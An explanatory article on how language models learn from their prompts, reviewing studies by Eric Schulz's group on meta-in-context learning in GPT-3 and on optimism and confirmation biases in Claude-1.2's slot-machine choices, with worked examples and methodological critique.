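# How language models learn from context: two studies from Eric Schulz's group on meta-in-context learning and asymmetric belief updating

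## In-context learning and the psychologist's way of testing it

In-context learning happens when a language model gets better at a task from examples or feedback in its prompt (the text a user gives it), while its weights stay the same. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what a neural network computes. During training, the network predicts the next word over a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The weights stay fixed after training, so the model loses what it learned from one prompt in the next unless the user includes the text again.

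Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, give a three-line prompt as the standard case. The first two lines are "hello->bonjour" and "thank you->merci", and the third stops after "goodbye->". A capable model continues with "au revoir" without being told to translate. Feedback can also replace examples. If a prompt lists the rewards from earlier choices, a model may choose better the next time.

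Eric Schulz's research group studies in-context learning with experiments that psychologists designed for people. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) reported that a model gets better at learning new tasks as it meets more tasks in one prompt. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) reported that models learn more from the good outcomes of their own choices than from the bad ones. Researchers still disagree about what a model does with the examples in its prompt, and the significance of both results depends partly on the answer.

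### What the examples do

On one account, a model uses the examples in a prompt to infer a hidden task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that documents are coherent. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation, so a network that predicts the next word well has to infer early on what kind of document it is processing. Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a concept. A prompt that states that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", calls for the same kind of inference, and GPT-3 answers "Polish".

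In their formula, the model's prediction is an average of what each concept would predict, weighted by how probable the prompt makes that concept. The weights come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies a concept's prior probability by the probability of the prompt under that concept. A prior is what a learner expects of a task before seeing any data from it. Suppose a network starts with a probability of 0.1 that the sentences will state nationalities and 0.9 that they will state occupations, and suppose "Einstein was German" is nine times as likely under nationalities as under occupations. One such sentence raises the probability of nationalities to 0.5, two raise it to 0.9, and three to 0.99.

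Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, in an artificial world where simple chains of hidden states generate all the text. Prompts join separate examples in ways that real text doesn't, such as jumping from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" in what is meant to resemble a biography. The proof holds if each example carries more information about the concept than these jumps destroy. It also assumes that the concept was among those behind the training text, so it doesn't cover tasks of a wholly new kind.

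Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones. They tested six models, the largest with 175 billion weights, on up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with sixteen examples in each prompt. The random labels generally lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes often lowered it more. Replacing the real inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. On this second account, the examples mainly show which task and format the user wants, and the skill itself comes from training.

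The accounts are more alike than they seem. A film review labelled with the wrong verdict still shows that the task is to judge film reviews, and a Bayesian learner could identify the right concept from that alone. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the random-label result similarly, as models recovering a task from training. Researchers still dispute how much models also use the pairing of inputs with outputs, which is the only thing that could teach them a new rule.

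Experiments with flipped labels test this, with mixed results. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B became less accurate as it saw more examples with systematically inverted labels, but it never adopted the inverted meanings. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models of several architectures did learn swapped labels on one family of tasks, and some improved further with more examples. Results also vary with the task. When the experimenters in *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of audio clips, two audio-language models still used the right answer format and recognised emotions about as well as before, but they transcribed speech noticeably worse.

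A model may have both abilities. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to different attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to use in predicting the next one. The heads for recognising a task attend more to the labels in the examples, and those for learning the mapping attend more to the new question.

The Bayesian account has produced some precise predictions. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist. The model's answers shifted slowly, then abruptly, then levelled off, as Bayes' rule implies. Predictions for data left out of the fit correlated with Llama's actual probabilities at 0.98. The fit required modifying standard Bayesian updating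 so that each example counted for less than the one before.

A good fit is still weak evidence that a model is Bayesian. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) notes that predictions that are accurate on average cannot establish this, and cites 2024 work in which language models violated a condition that Bayesian predictors must meet when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, such a predictor's current forecasts must not imply that its later forecasts will shift in a particular direction.

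Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, treated a written description of a task as a prior and measured how many examples it was worth. In one of their regression problems, a reliable and very specific description is worth about 106 examples to an ideal Bayesian learner. When answering immediately, every language model they tested made far less use of highly specific descriptions than the ideal learner did. When the models reasoned before answering, most came close to the ideal. This matters for the studies by Schulz's group because their prompts asked for the next number or choice straight away.

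### Bandits and regret

When a test uses familiar labels, a model may already have learned the answer in training. In a two-armed bandit task, the player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and must learn their payoffs by trying them. One advantage of this task is that the machines are newly invented, so the model can't have learned their payoffs from training text.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by not making the best choice. Suppose machine A gives one point with probability 0.75 and machine B gives one point with probability 0.25. The player doesn't know these probabilities and plays four trials.

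| Trial | Choice | Points received | Average payoff of the choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Regret in this version compares average payoffs, so a lucky or unlucky result doesn't affect the score. The first choice adds regret even though it won a point, because another option pays more on average. The fourth was the right choice and adds none, although it won nothing. If regret falls from early to late trials over many such games, the player is learning.

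Priors also affect choices here. A player who expects hundreds of points from an untried machine will be disappointed by a payout of four and switch, while a player who expects nothing will stay. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured GPT-3's prior by prompting it before each game to estimate how rewarding a machine would be.

### The group and its tests of GPT-3

Schulz studied psychology, statistics and computer science, and led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen from 2019 to 2023. He has directed the Institute for Human-Centered AI at Helmholtz Munich since December 2023, according to the institute's profile page, *Dr. Eric Schulz*. Marcel Binz, a cognitive scientist and co-author of both studies, also moved from Tübingen to Helmholtz Munich. Julian Coda-Forno, Johannes Schubert and Akshay Jagadish worked with them at the Tübingen institute,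 and by 2024 Jagadish also had a Munich affiliation.

In a 2024 Helmholtz Munich interview, *Teaching AI Psychological Skills for Better Diagnosis and Therapies*, Schulz said he uses psychology's tools on language models because the models are a black box and "we cannot understand them just by looking at their weights." He said his biggest challenge was persuading people that the field is a serious one.

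Binz and Schulz (2023) had argued more specifically, in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, that scores alone were becoming less informative because models already beat people on most standard benchmarks. Psychologists design experiments to distinguish between different ways of solving the same problem, so their methods can help researchers learn how a model succeeds.

They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, starting with twelve short scenarios from the psychology literature. One describes Linda, an outspoken and politically active woman, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is an active feminist. The second option cannot be more likely, but most people choose it, and so did GPT-3. The model got six of the twelve scenarios right, and its six errors were all ones that people commonly make.

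Binz and Schulz did not trust this result, partly because the scenarios are famous and GPT-3's training data may have included them along with the usual answers. Small changes to the problems also led GPT-3 to make mistakes. In one problem, every cab in a city is either blue or green, yet GPT-3 put the probability that a cab was black at 20%. It also solved a logic puzzle about four cards but got it wrong when the same cards came in a different order.

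They therefore turned to tasks newly generated by a program, including a bandit task called the horizon task. In each game, the first four choices are fixed, and the player then makes either one or six free choices. Over the whole experiment, GPT-3 had a lower mean regret than people (2.72 against 3.24), but it played differently. In the long games it started out better than people but improved less. People also tend to try the machine they know less about when many choices remain, because they can still use what they learn. GPT-3 showed no sign of this. In the preprint of the same study, Binz and Schulz (2022) add that it tended to repeat whichever option it had already seen more often, even without a good reason. They suspected this was a side effect of its training, because in ordinary text a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

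### From choices to parameters

GPT-3 would have looked like a slightly better human player if judged only by its regret. Binz and Schulz found the differences from human players by fitting a statistical model to its choices, and the later studies use the same method. The group records what a language model chooses and what it receives, fits a simple model of learning to these data, and examines the fitted parameters.

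Schubert and colleagues use the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic of research on learning. It keeps an expected value for each machine and corrects it after every outcome:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate is the fraction of that error added to the value. A second parameter controls how strictly choices follow the values.

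The four trials above show how choices can reveal a learning rate. If both machines start with a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.8, the win on trial 1 raises B to 0.9 and the loss on trial 2 lowers it to 0.18, well below A. With a learning rate of 0.1, B goes to 0.55 and then to 0.495, almost level with A. If the second parameter is 5, a learner with the higher rate picks A on trial 3 with a probability of 83%, and a learner with the lower rate does so with a probability of 51%. The player did pick A, which counts in favour of the higher rate, but a single choice is weak evidence. To fit a model, researchers repeat the calculation over the whole record and search for the parameters that best account for the choices. They can then compare rival models with a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

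The result summarises behaviour in the same terms that psychologists use for people, which lets us compare the two, but it doesn't show how the language model computes its choices. A language model processes the entire list of payouts again at every trial. It might count wins, or choose the machine that paid last, and still make choices that the Rescorla-Wagner model fits well. A fitted learning rate of 0.8 is therefore no evidence that some part of the network stores a value for machine B and corrects it.

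Richard Shiffrin and Melanie Mitchell made a related criticism of the GPT-3 study in a commentary, *Probing the psychology of AI models*. They welcomed the approach but wished that Binz and Schulz had been able to explain why GPT-3 succeeded in some cases and failed in others. They thought the lack of an explanation was understandable, since behavioural scientists have run such experiments on people for over a century and that work is still far from complete.

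Fitted parameters can mislead even as descriptions of behaviour, as the group itself has shown. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' numerical predictions reflect a prior for smooth or jagged curves. The predictions were more probable under jagged priors. But the same analysis also favoured jagged priors for a statistical learner that they had built with a smooth prior, partly because jagged priors allow a wider range of predictions. After they corrected for this, smoother priors did better in some cases.

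## Meta-in-context learning: getting better at learning within one prompt

A prompt can hold several learning tasks in a row, each with its own examples. In ordinary in-context learning, a model improves within one task, as when it predicts the fifth example better than the first. Meta-in-context learning occurs when earlier tasks in the prompt make the model better at learning later ones. A model shows this if it does better on the fifth task than on the first after seeing the same number of examples from each.

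Most earlier research on meta-learning, or learning to learn, changed the weights. In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million weights, on a large collection of language tasks. At each step they gave it solved examples from one task, had it predict the answer to one more, and adjusted the weights to make the right answer more likely. In a set-up with 61 training tasks and 26 different test tasks, this raised the average test score from 38.2 to 43.3. A model trained this way keeps its advantage in every later prompt, whereas GPT-3's gains lasted only within one prompt because Coda-Forno and colleagues did not change its weights.

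### Five machines with falling lines

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran most of their experiments on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. In the simplest experiment, the prompt described five machines that each turn an input x into an output y by a different function. GPT-3 predicted the output for five inputs per machine, and the correct output was added to the prompt after each prediction. By the last prediction, the prompt contained 24 input-output pairs, 20 of them from the other four machines.

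Each machine's outputs followed a straight line with a little noise. In preliminary runs, GPT-3's predictions had tended towards rising lines with positive values, so the experimenters chose falling ones to see whether experience with earlier machines could override this tendency. The slopes were around −2 and the intercepts (the output when x is 0) around −100. Over 100 simulated runs, errors shrank both within machines and from one machine to the next. In a regression of the error on trial number and task number, the coefficients were −30.6 for trials and −13.3 for tasks, both statistically significant. GPT-3 also improved across tasks when the functions were quadratic.

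The paper says it reports mean squared error, but the values are too small for that. Inputs ran from 0 to 100 and slopes varied with a standard deviation of 1, so even a forecaster who knew exactly how the machines were distributed would have an average squared error of about 3,300 on the first guess. The paper's graph shows errors only from 0 to 200, which would fit absolute errors.

To measure GPT-3's prior, Coda-Forno and colleagues had it predict outputs for 20 evenly spaced inputs before it saw any data from the next machine, and they fed its predictions back as if they were observations. Before the first machine, the predicted lines sloped upward. After two machines they sloped downward, and after three their intercepts had moved from about zero to about −100. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 improves across tasks by adapting its prior.

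### A better first guess or faster learning

The authors describe the result as in-context learning improving itself. But a learner can make smaller errors on later tasks without learning any faster, simply by starting from a better guess. These invented errors show the difference:

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Fifth task after a better first guess | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
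| Fifth task with faster learning | 90 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

A regression with one effect for trials and another for tasks can't distinguish the last two rows, because it assumes that errors fall by the same amount per trial in every task. Distinguishing them requires an interaction term, which measures whether the effect of a trial changes across tasks. Coda-Forno and colleagues plot the error curves for the first and fifth tasks but report no such term in the paper or its appendix. Even an interaction would need careful interpretation, since a learner with a good first guess has less error left to remove.

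In a different check, reported in the appendix, the authors added a measure of how closely each machine's slope and intercept resembled those of earlier machines, and the effect of task number disappeared. Earlier machines helped only if they were like the new one, as one would expect if GPT-3 was using them to form a prior.

However, a good prior can also speed up learning, so the two explanations aren't mutually exclusive. In the paper's sample prompt, the fifth machine gives −209 for an input of 52. A learner who knows that intercepts are always near −100 can infer a slope of about −2.1 from that single pair, and would then correctly predict −138 for an input of 18. A learner who didn't know this would need a second pair, because infinitely many lines pass through the first point. GPT-3's imagined lines did move to the correct intercept, so it may have learned faster in this sense. A larger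 drop in error between the first and second guesses on later machines would be evidence of this, but the authors did not test for it.

### Five casinos

In the second experiment, GPT-3 visited five fictional casinos, each with two slot machines, and played ten times in each casino. The machines' average payoffs varied around zero with a standard deviation of 8, and individual payouts varied around those averages with a standard deviation of about 5.7. Here GPT-3 could learn only from the results of its own choices.

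Across 500 runs, GPT-3's regret fell during the first four trials in a casino and then levelled off. It also fell from one casino to the next. At first, GPT-3 did worse than a greedy player, which always picks the machine with the higher estimated payoff. After four casinos, it did as well as the greedy player and slightly worse than a player that also gives a bonus to machines it knows less about.

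The coefficients were −0.221 for trials and −0.031 for tasks (casinos). Both predictors were probably put on a common scale first, because the confidence intervals are equally wide even though there are ten trials and only five casinos. If so, in the original units, regret fell by about 0.08 points per trial and 0.02 per casino. The gain across casinos was small, since average regret was between one and two points.

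The payoff GPT-3 said it expected from a machine averaged 545 before the first casino and 6.5 at the end. The first figure is a poor guide to a typical answer, because the standard deviation was 6,359 and a few enormous numbers could account for the high average. Coda-Forno and colleagues say the final prior closely matches the true distribution, yet the true average was 0. GPT-3's prompt recorded only the machines it had picked, so a prior based on that record should be too high. The better of two such machines pays about 4.5 on average (8 divided by the square root of pi), so a player who always chose it would see payouts around that level.

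### Did the strategy change?

The authors also argue that GPT-3 changed how it chose. They used a regression that the psychologist Samuel Gershman had developed to separate three ways of exploring. A formula estimates the value of each machine from the payouts so far, along with the uncertainty of that estimate, and the regression predicts the next choice from three quantities:

- The difference in estimated value. A player who relies on this picks the better-looking machine more reliably as the gap widens.
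- The difference in uncertainty. A positive weight means the player favours the machine it knows less about.
- The difference in value divided by the total uncertainty. This describes Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a plausible value for each machine at random and picks the higher one.

Suppose one machine looks 4 points better than the other, and the uncertainties are 3 and 4. The total uncertainty is the square root of 3² + 4², or 5, and a Thompson sampler picks the better-looking machine 79% of the time. If both uncertainties double, that falls to 66%.

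GPT-3's choices followed the difference in value (a weight of 0.307), more strongly in later casinos (an interaction of 0.128 with task number). It avoided the more uncertain machine (−0.160), but slightly less in later casinos (0.046). The weight on the third quantity was negative, but its size is unclear because the printed coefficient, −0.400, doesn't match its test statistic. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had learned to more consistently exploit what it knew.

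A changed prior could produce much of this without any change of strategy. A player who always picks the machine with the higher expected reward will leave one that has just given 10 if they expect hundreds from the untried one, and will stay once that expectation has dropped to 6.5. But the regression computes values with its own formula, and the paper describes no adjustment for GPT-3's changing expectations. With a starting value near zero, the regression would classify the switch as choosing the lower-valued machine and the later stay as a greedy choice.

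Lower expectations don't explain the change in the weight on uncertainty as easily, because they should make untried machines less attractive, yet GPT-3 came to avoid them less. This is some evidence that more than the expected payoff changed, though the shift was slight. It could also reflect a weaker habit of repetition, since a player who repeats a choice keeps choosing the machine it knows better. To test whether a changing prior alone could produce the shift, one could simulate a player with a fixed rule and a changing prior, then run the same regression on its choices.

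### Real data and exam questions

For a more realistic test, the group took 42 datasets from a collection of real regression problems. Each prompt contained five datasets with five data points each, and GPT-3 had to predict one number from five others. On the fifth dataset, it matched Bayesian linear regression and did slightly worse than a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees.

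Most of the gain was in GPT-3's first guess, before it had seen any data from the new dataset. The experimenters had rescaled every variable to run from −1 to 1, and GPT-3 could see this range in the earlier datasets. The share of its predictions at or beyond the limits fell substantially. Knowing the range is useful, but it is a fact about the experiment's scaling that GPT-3 could have learned from almost any earlier dataset.

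Errors were also smaller when a data point resembled those in the earlier datasets, with a coefficient of −0.147, against −0.089 for trial number. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3 learned more than the range of values. But their measure compares individual data points, so a point with typical values would score high on similarity and might be easier to predict anyway.

The last experiment used science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. GPT-3 answered each question after seeing zero, one or two solved examples from the same subject. In some prompts, six solved questions from two other subjects came first. These six questions helped most when there were no examples from the same subject, raising accuracy from 32.7% to 55.1%. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

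GPT-3 is very unlikely to have learned anatomy from algebra questions. Its near-chance score without examples suggests that it often failed to express what it knew, perhaps because it didn't reply in the expected form. Questions from another subject still show the possible answers and the format, two of the four things that examples can convey according to The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*. The benefit was smaller once the prompt included a question from the same subject, which fits this explanation because that question also shows the format. The obvious control would be six questions with random answers, but the paper doesn't include one.

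Format can't be the whole explanation, though. Every subject on the full exam uses the same format, but two open-weight models, MPT-30b and Falcon-40b, both did modestly better when the earlier subjects had names closer in meaning to the current one.

### Which models showed the effect

Falcon-40b, the Llama-2 models and three smaller versions of GPT-3 showed no meta-in-context learning on the falling lines, but MPT-30b did. The group tried GPT-4 only on the real datasets. It was slightly worse than GPT-3, both before and after seeing the earlier tasks, although it too did better on similar data. GPT-4 sometimes declined to make a first prediction because it had no information about how the variables were related, so the experimenters added an instruction to guess.

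Coda-Forno and colleagues speculated that training on longer stretches of text might matter, since MPT-30b could process about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and Llama-2 about 4,000. But the prompts in the line experiment held at most 25 short pairs, so they would have fitted easily within either model's limit. GPT-3's results also count against the idea, because it showed the effect even though its limit was too low for the longer MMLU subjects.

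Later work on the length of training passages partly supports the idea. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models on the same amount of text, cut into passages of different lengths. Scores on language-understanding tests peaked at around 2,000 tokens and declined at longer lengths. They also note that the long-context versions of two published model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, do worse than the short-context versions in tests with and without examples. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning models with relevant documents in the prompt made them depend more on such documents and do worse without them. Training with informative context can therefore make a model rely more on its prompt, as the guess about MPT-30b requires, but the study did not test learning across tasks.

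### Longer prompts and newer models

The 2023 experiments used a handful of examples per task because GPT-3 could process so little text at once. The authors hoped later models would allow larger experiments. Such models now exist, but most research on them has put many examples of a single task in the prompt.

Adding examples to a prompt usually helps, up to a point. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), performance generally rose with the number of examples, then levelled off and began to fall as the prompt approached the model's limit. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found steady gains in classification but no consistent trend in reasoning. They then removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the question or the 10% least similar. In classification, removing the similar ones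 hurt performance much more, so models seem to benefit from long prompts partly by finding a close match. On tasks that require learning from all the examples together, many models got markedly worse by 16,000 tokens. This matters for meta-in-context learning because a model has to draw on all the earlier tasks to form a prior over tasks.

*EvaLearn* (2025) comes closer to the original question. Researchers at ByteDance and two Chinese universities wrote 648 hard problems and arranged them in sequences of seven related ones, such as sliding puzzles of different sizes. Nine models solved each sequence in order, with their earlier answers and detailed feedback in the prompt. Compared with solving the problems separately, five models improved and four got worse, though two of the changes were only 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 54.3% to 64.8%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 55.7%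 to 46.4%, so a model's ability on single problems did not reliably predict whether it would benefit from experience. Seven of the nine improved in mathematics and seven declined in summarisation. Because each problem called for one answer, the test can show whether models get better at solving problems, but not whether they need fewer examples to learn a new one.

Other researchers have models write down what they learn and use the notes later. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), one model reads a second model's attempts at some tasks and rewrites the second model's standing instructions. The first model is judged by how well the second then does on different tasks. *Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (2026) includes a small transfer test of a related method. Starting from lessons learned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model scored 83.6% on the harder MATH-500,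 against 85.1% when it used the method on MATH-500 alone. Transfer worked better in some directions than in others, though some of the difference may be noise.

The most direct later test of learning across tasks had a negative result. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of an invisible grid. They gave models the words in the order of a long random walk across the grid, so that neighbouring words in the text were also neighbours on the grid. The models then saw a few pairs of words related by a rule such as "two squares down" and had to apply the rule to a new word. Open-weight models did poorly, even though their internal activity reflected the shape of the grid. They still did poorly when the prompt began with worked examples of the whole exercise, which should produce meta-in-context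 learning.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer. Some of these models did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. When the researchers wrote out the coordinates of every word, the Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly. They could learn the rule from a few examples but failed when they first had to work out the grid from the walk.

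## Asymmetric belief updating: learning more from good news about one's own choices

In the casino experiment, GPT-3 learned from the payouts of the machines it chose, but Coda-Forno and colleagues did not examine whether it learned as much from bad payouts as from good ones. Schubert and colleagues tested this on Claude-1.2, an early Anthropic model, with three slot-machine tasks adapted from experiments on people. In each task, they fitted learning rates to the model's choices and compared them with human players' learning rates.

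### One learning rate or two

The Rescorla-Wagner model uses the same learning rate for every prediction error. A two-rate version uses the rate α⁺ when the reward r is higher than the machine's value V, and the rate α⁻ when it is lower:

V(new) = V(old) + α⁺ × (r − V(old)) if r > V(old)

V(new) = V(old) + α⁻ × (r − V(old)) if r < V(old)

If the two rates are equal, this is the original model again. Both versions turn values into choices with the softmax rule. For machines A and B, the probability of choosing A is:

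P(A) = exp(β × V(A)) / [exp(β × V(A)) + exp(β × V(B))]

A player with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the machine with the higher value.

In the first task, Claude's fitted learning rates were 0.86 for positive prediction errors and 0.08 for negative ones. Suppose two machines each pay either 0.5 dollars or nothing, and both start with a value of 0.25. The player plays one machine twice, winning the first time and losing the second. The last column gives the probability of choosing that machine again if β is 5.

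| Learning rates | Value after the win | Value after the loss | Same machine again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 and 0.08 | 0.465 | 0.428 | 71% |
| 0.5 for both | 0.375 | 0.188 | 42% |

With Claude's rates, the machine would have to lose eight times in a row after the win before its value fell below that of the untried one, compared with just once with a single rate of 0.5.

Over many plays, unequal learning rates also distort the learned values. A machine that pays out a quarter of the time is worth 0.125 dollars per play, but a learner with Claude's rates would value it at about 0.39 on average. A machine that pays out three quarters of the time is worth 0.375, and the learner would value it at about 0.485. The learner would overvalue both machines, and the difference between them would shrink from 0.25 to about 0.09.

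### Optimism and confirmation

Schubert and colleagues call a higher learning rate for positive prediction errors than for negative ones an optimism bias. In an older use of the term, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot's *The optimism bias* (2011) describes people's tendency to overestimate how likely good things are to happen to them and underestimate how likely bad things are, such as divorce or cancer. That is a bias in what people expect, whereas a learning rate describes how much an outcome changes an expectation.

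The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which Sharot's participants estimated their own chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes and learned the average probability after each estimate. People who revise their estimates more after good news than after bad will end up too hopeful. But someone can also be too hopeful from the start and learn equally from both kinds of news.

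The term "confirmation bias" also has several meanings. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models work out a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and getting feedback. The models often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess instead of ones that might refute it. Confirmation bias here concerns which evidence a model looks for, whereas in the slot-machine studies it concerns how much a model learns from an outcome it has already seen.

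The definitions in *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) make the difference between positivity and confirmation bias exact. Positivity bias, another name for optimism bias in these experiments, means that α⁺ is higher than α⁻ for the machine the player chose. Confirmation bias requires this as well, and also that α⁻ is higher than α⁺ for the machine the player did not choose. A player who simply likes good news would respond differently to the unchosen machine:

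| Outcome | Player who favours good news | Player with a confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen machine does better than expected | Learns more | Learns more |
| Chosen machine does worse than expected | Learns less | Learns less |
| Unchosen machine does better than expected | Learns more | Learns less |
| Unchosen machine does worse than expected | Learns less | Learns more |

An experiment that shows only the chosen machine's payout can't distinguish the two players.

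### Only the chosen machine's payout

The first task copies an experiment from *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues, 2017). Fifty people in a brain scanner chose between abstract symbols that paid either half a euro or nothing. Each of the four pairs of symbols appeared 24 times. In two pairs, one symbol paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the other two, both symbols had the same chance of paying out, either 25% or 75%.

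The average learning rates were 0.36 for positive prediction errors and 0.22 for negative ones, but only half of the participants showed a clear asymmetry. The single-rate model was better for 25 people and the two-rate model for the other 25, whose average rates were 0.27 and 0.04. The groups also differed in their raw choices. When both symbols paid out only a quarter of the time, the two-rate group chose their favourite in 73% of trials, compared with 62% for the single-rate group.

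Schubert and colleagues presented the four pairs as four casinos and had Claude-1.2 make 96 visits in each of 50 runs. Before every choice, the prompt listed the earlier payouts. The experimenters labelled the machines with random letters, excluding five that Claude tended to favour or avoid. Claude's regret fell from 0.09 dollars on the first visit to a casino to 0.05 on the last. If both models are treated as equally likely beforehand, the two-rate model has an average posterior probability of 0.94 given the data.

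Claude's rates of 0.86 and 0.08 are much further apart than the human averages. They look more like those of the 25 people whom the two-rate model fitted better. Those people also largely ignored losses, but Claude responded far more strongly to wins than they did.

All 50 runs used the same model at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes it give its most probable answer, so they differed mainly in the payouts, the letters and the order of visits. They give a precise estimate of how Claude-1.2 plays this game, but unlike data from 50 people, they can't show individual differences like those Lefebvre and colleagues found.

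A machine's value always lies between 0 and 0.5 dollars, so every win is better than expected and every loss is worse. The result could therefore mean that Claude gives more weight to wins, rather than to outcomes that are better than expected. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to include wins that are smaller than the player expected.

### Other models and payouts

Schubert and colleagues repeated this task on seven more models: Claude-2.1, Claude-3 Haiku, GPT-4 and four versions of Llama-2. All seven learned significantly more from positive prediction errors. The group also tested Claude-1.2 on six new formats of the task, with two, three or four machines per casino and payouts of either 1 and 0 or 0.5 and −0.5 dollars. The asymmetry appeared in every format.

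The negative payouts are a useful check because a payout of zero might not seem bad enough to learn from. Lefebvre and colleagues had made the same check with 35 people who could lose half a euro, and found learning rates of 0.45 for good news and 0.18 for bad news. But these checks all used the task that shows only the chosen machine's payout. The results for unchosen machines and for other players' choices come only from Claude-1.2.

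The four Llama-2 models were a base version and a chat version at each of two sizes, 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Schubert and colleagues used them to estimate the effects of size and of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. RLHF was associated with a 0.21 wider gap between the two learning rates. Each additional billion weights was associated with a 0.0043 narrower gap, a total difference of 0.27 between the small and large models.

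Four models are too few to establish either effect in general. The regression estimates a baseline, an effect of RLHF and an effect of size, which leaves only one model to check the estimates against. Both effects had p-values below 0.001, but this precision must come from repeated runs of the same four models, so it is evidence that these models differ but not that others would differ in the same way. The chat versions had also learned from example answers before RLHF, so RLHF may not explain the whole difference.

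Another comparison of base and chat models suggests that such effects can depend on the model family. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the probability that something would turn out well and, separately, that it would turn out badly. Their score is how far the sum of the two answers exceeds 100%. The chat version scored higher than the base version in all four Llama pairs and lower in all five Qwen pairs. The score measures inconsistency, although Cho and Koshiyama treat it as a measure of optimism in Sharot's sense. A model that answers 70% for success and 40% for failure gets the same score as one that answers 40% and 70%. The results still show that chat training can shift probability judgments in opposite directions in different families.

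### Both machines' payouts

Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, distinguished a liking for good news from confirmation bias. Twenty people saw only the payout of the option they chose, and another twenty also saw what the other option would have paid. Both groups learned more from good news about their own choice than from bad news. The second group also learned more from bad news about the option they had turned down than from good news, as confirmation bias predicts.

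The researchers then simplified their model from four learning rates to two. One rate applied to outcomes that supported the choice, whether the chosen option did well or the other option did badly, and the second applied to outcomes that counted against it. The two-rate model fitted better than the four-rate model after a penalty for extra parameters.

For Claude, Schubert and colleagues adapted a later experiment by Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and others, published in 2020. Claude visited 16 casinos 40 times each, in 24 runs, and could gain or lose a point on each play. In half of the casinos the machines paid out 90% and 60% of the time, and in the other half 40% and 10%. Eight casinos also showed the payout of the machine that Claude had not chosen. This information lowered Claude's final regret, which was 0.02 in those casinos and 0.07 in the others.

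The fitted learning rates showed that Claude, like people, learned more from positive than from negative prediction errors about the chosen machine, and more from negative than from positive ones about the unchosen machine. A model with one learning rate for confirming outcomes and another for disconfirming outcomes had a posterior probability of 0.93 when compared with the model with four rates.

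These rates are harder to interpret than those from the first task because someone else played on half of the visits, and Claude's prompt listed those outcomes too. Schubert and colleagues write that they ignored these visits in this analysis, but they write in the appendix that they did not fit separate rates for Claude's choices and the other player's. If they left the other player's outcomes out of the fitted values, those values lacked about half of the information in the prompt. If they included those outcomes, the rates combine learning from Claude's own choices with learning from someone else's.

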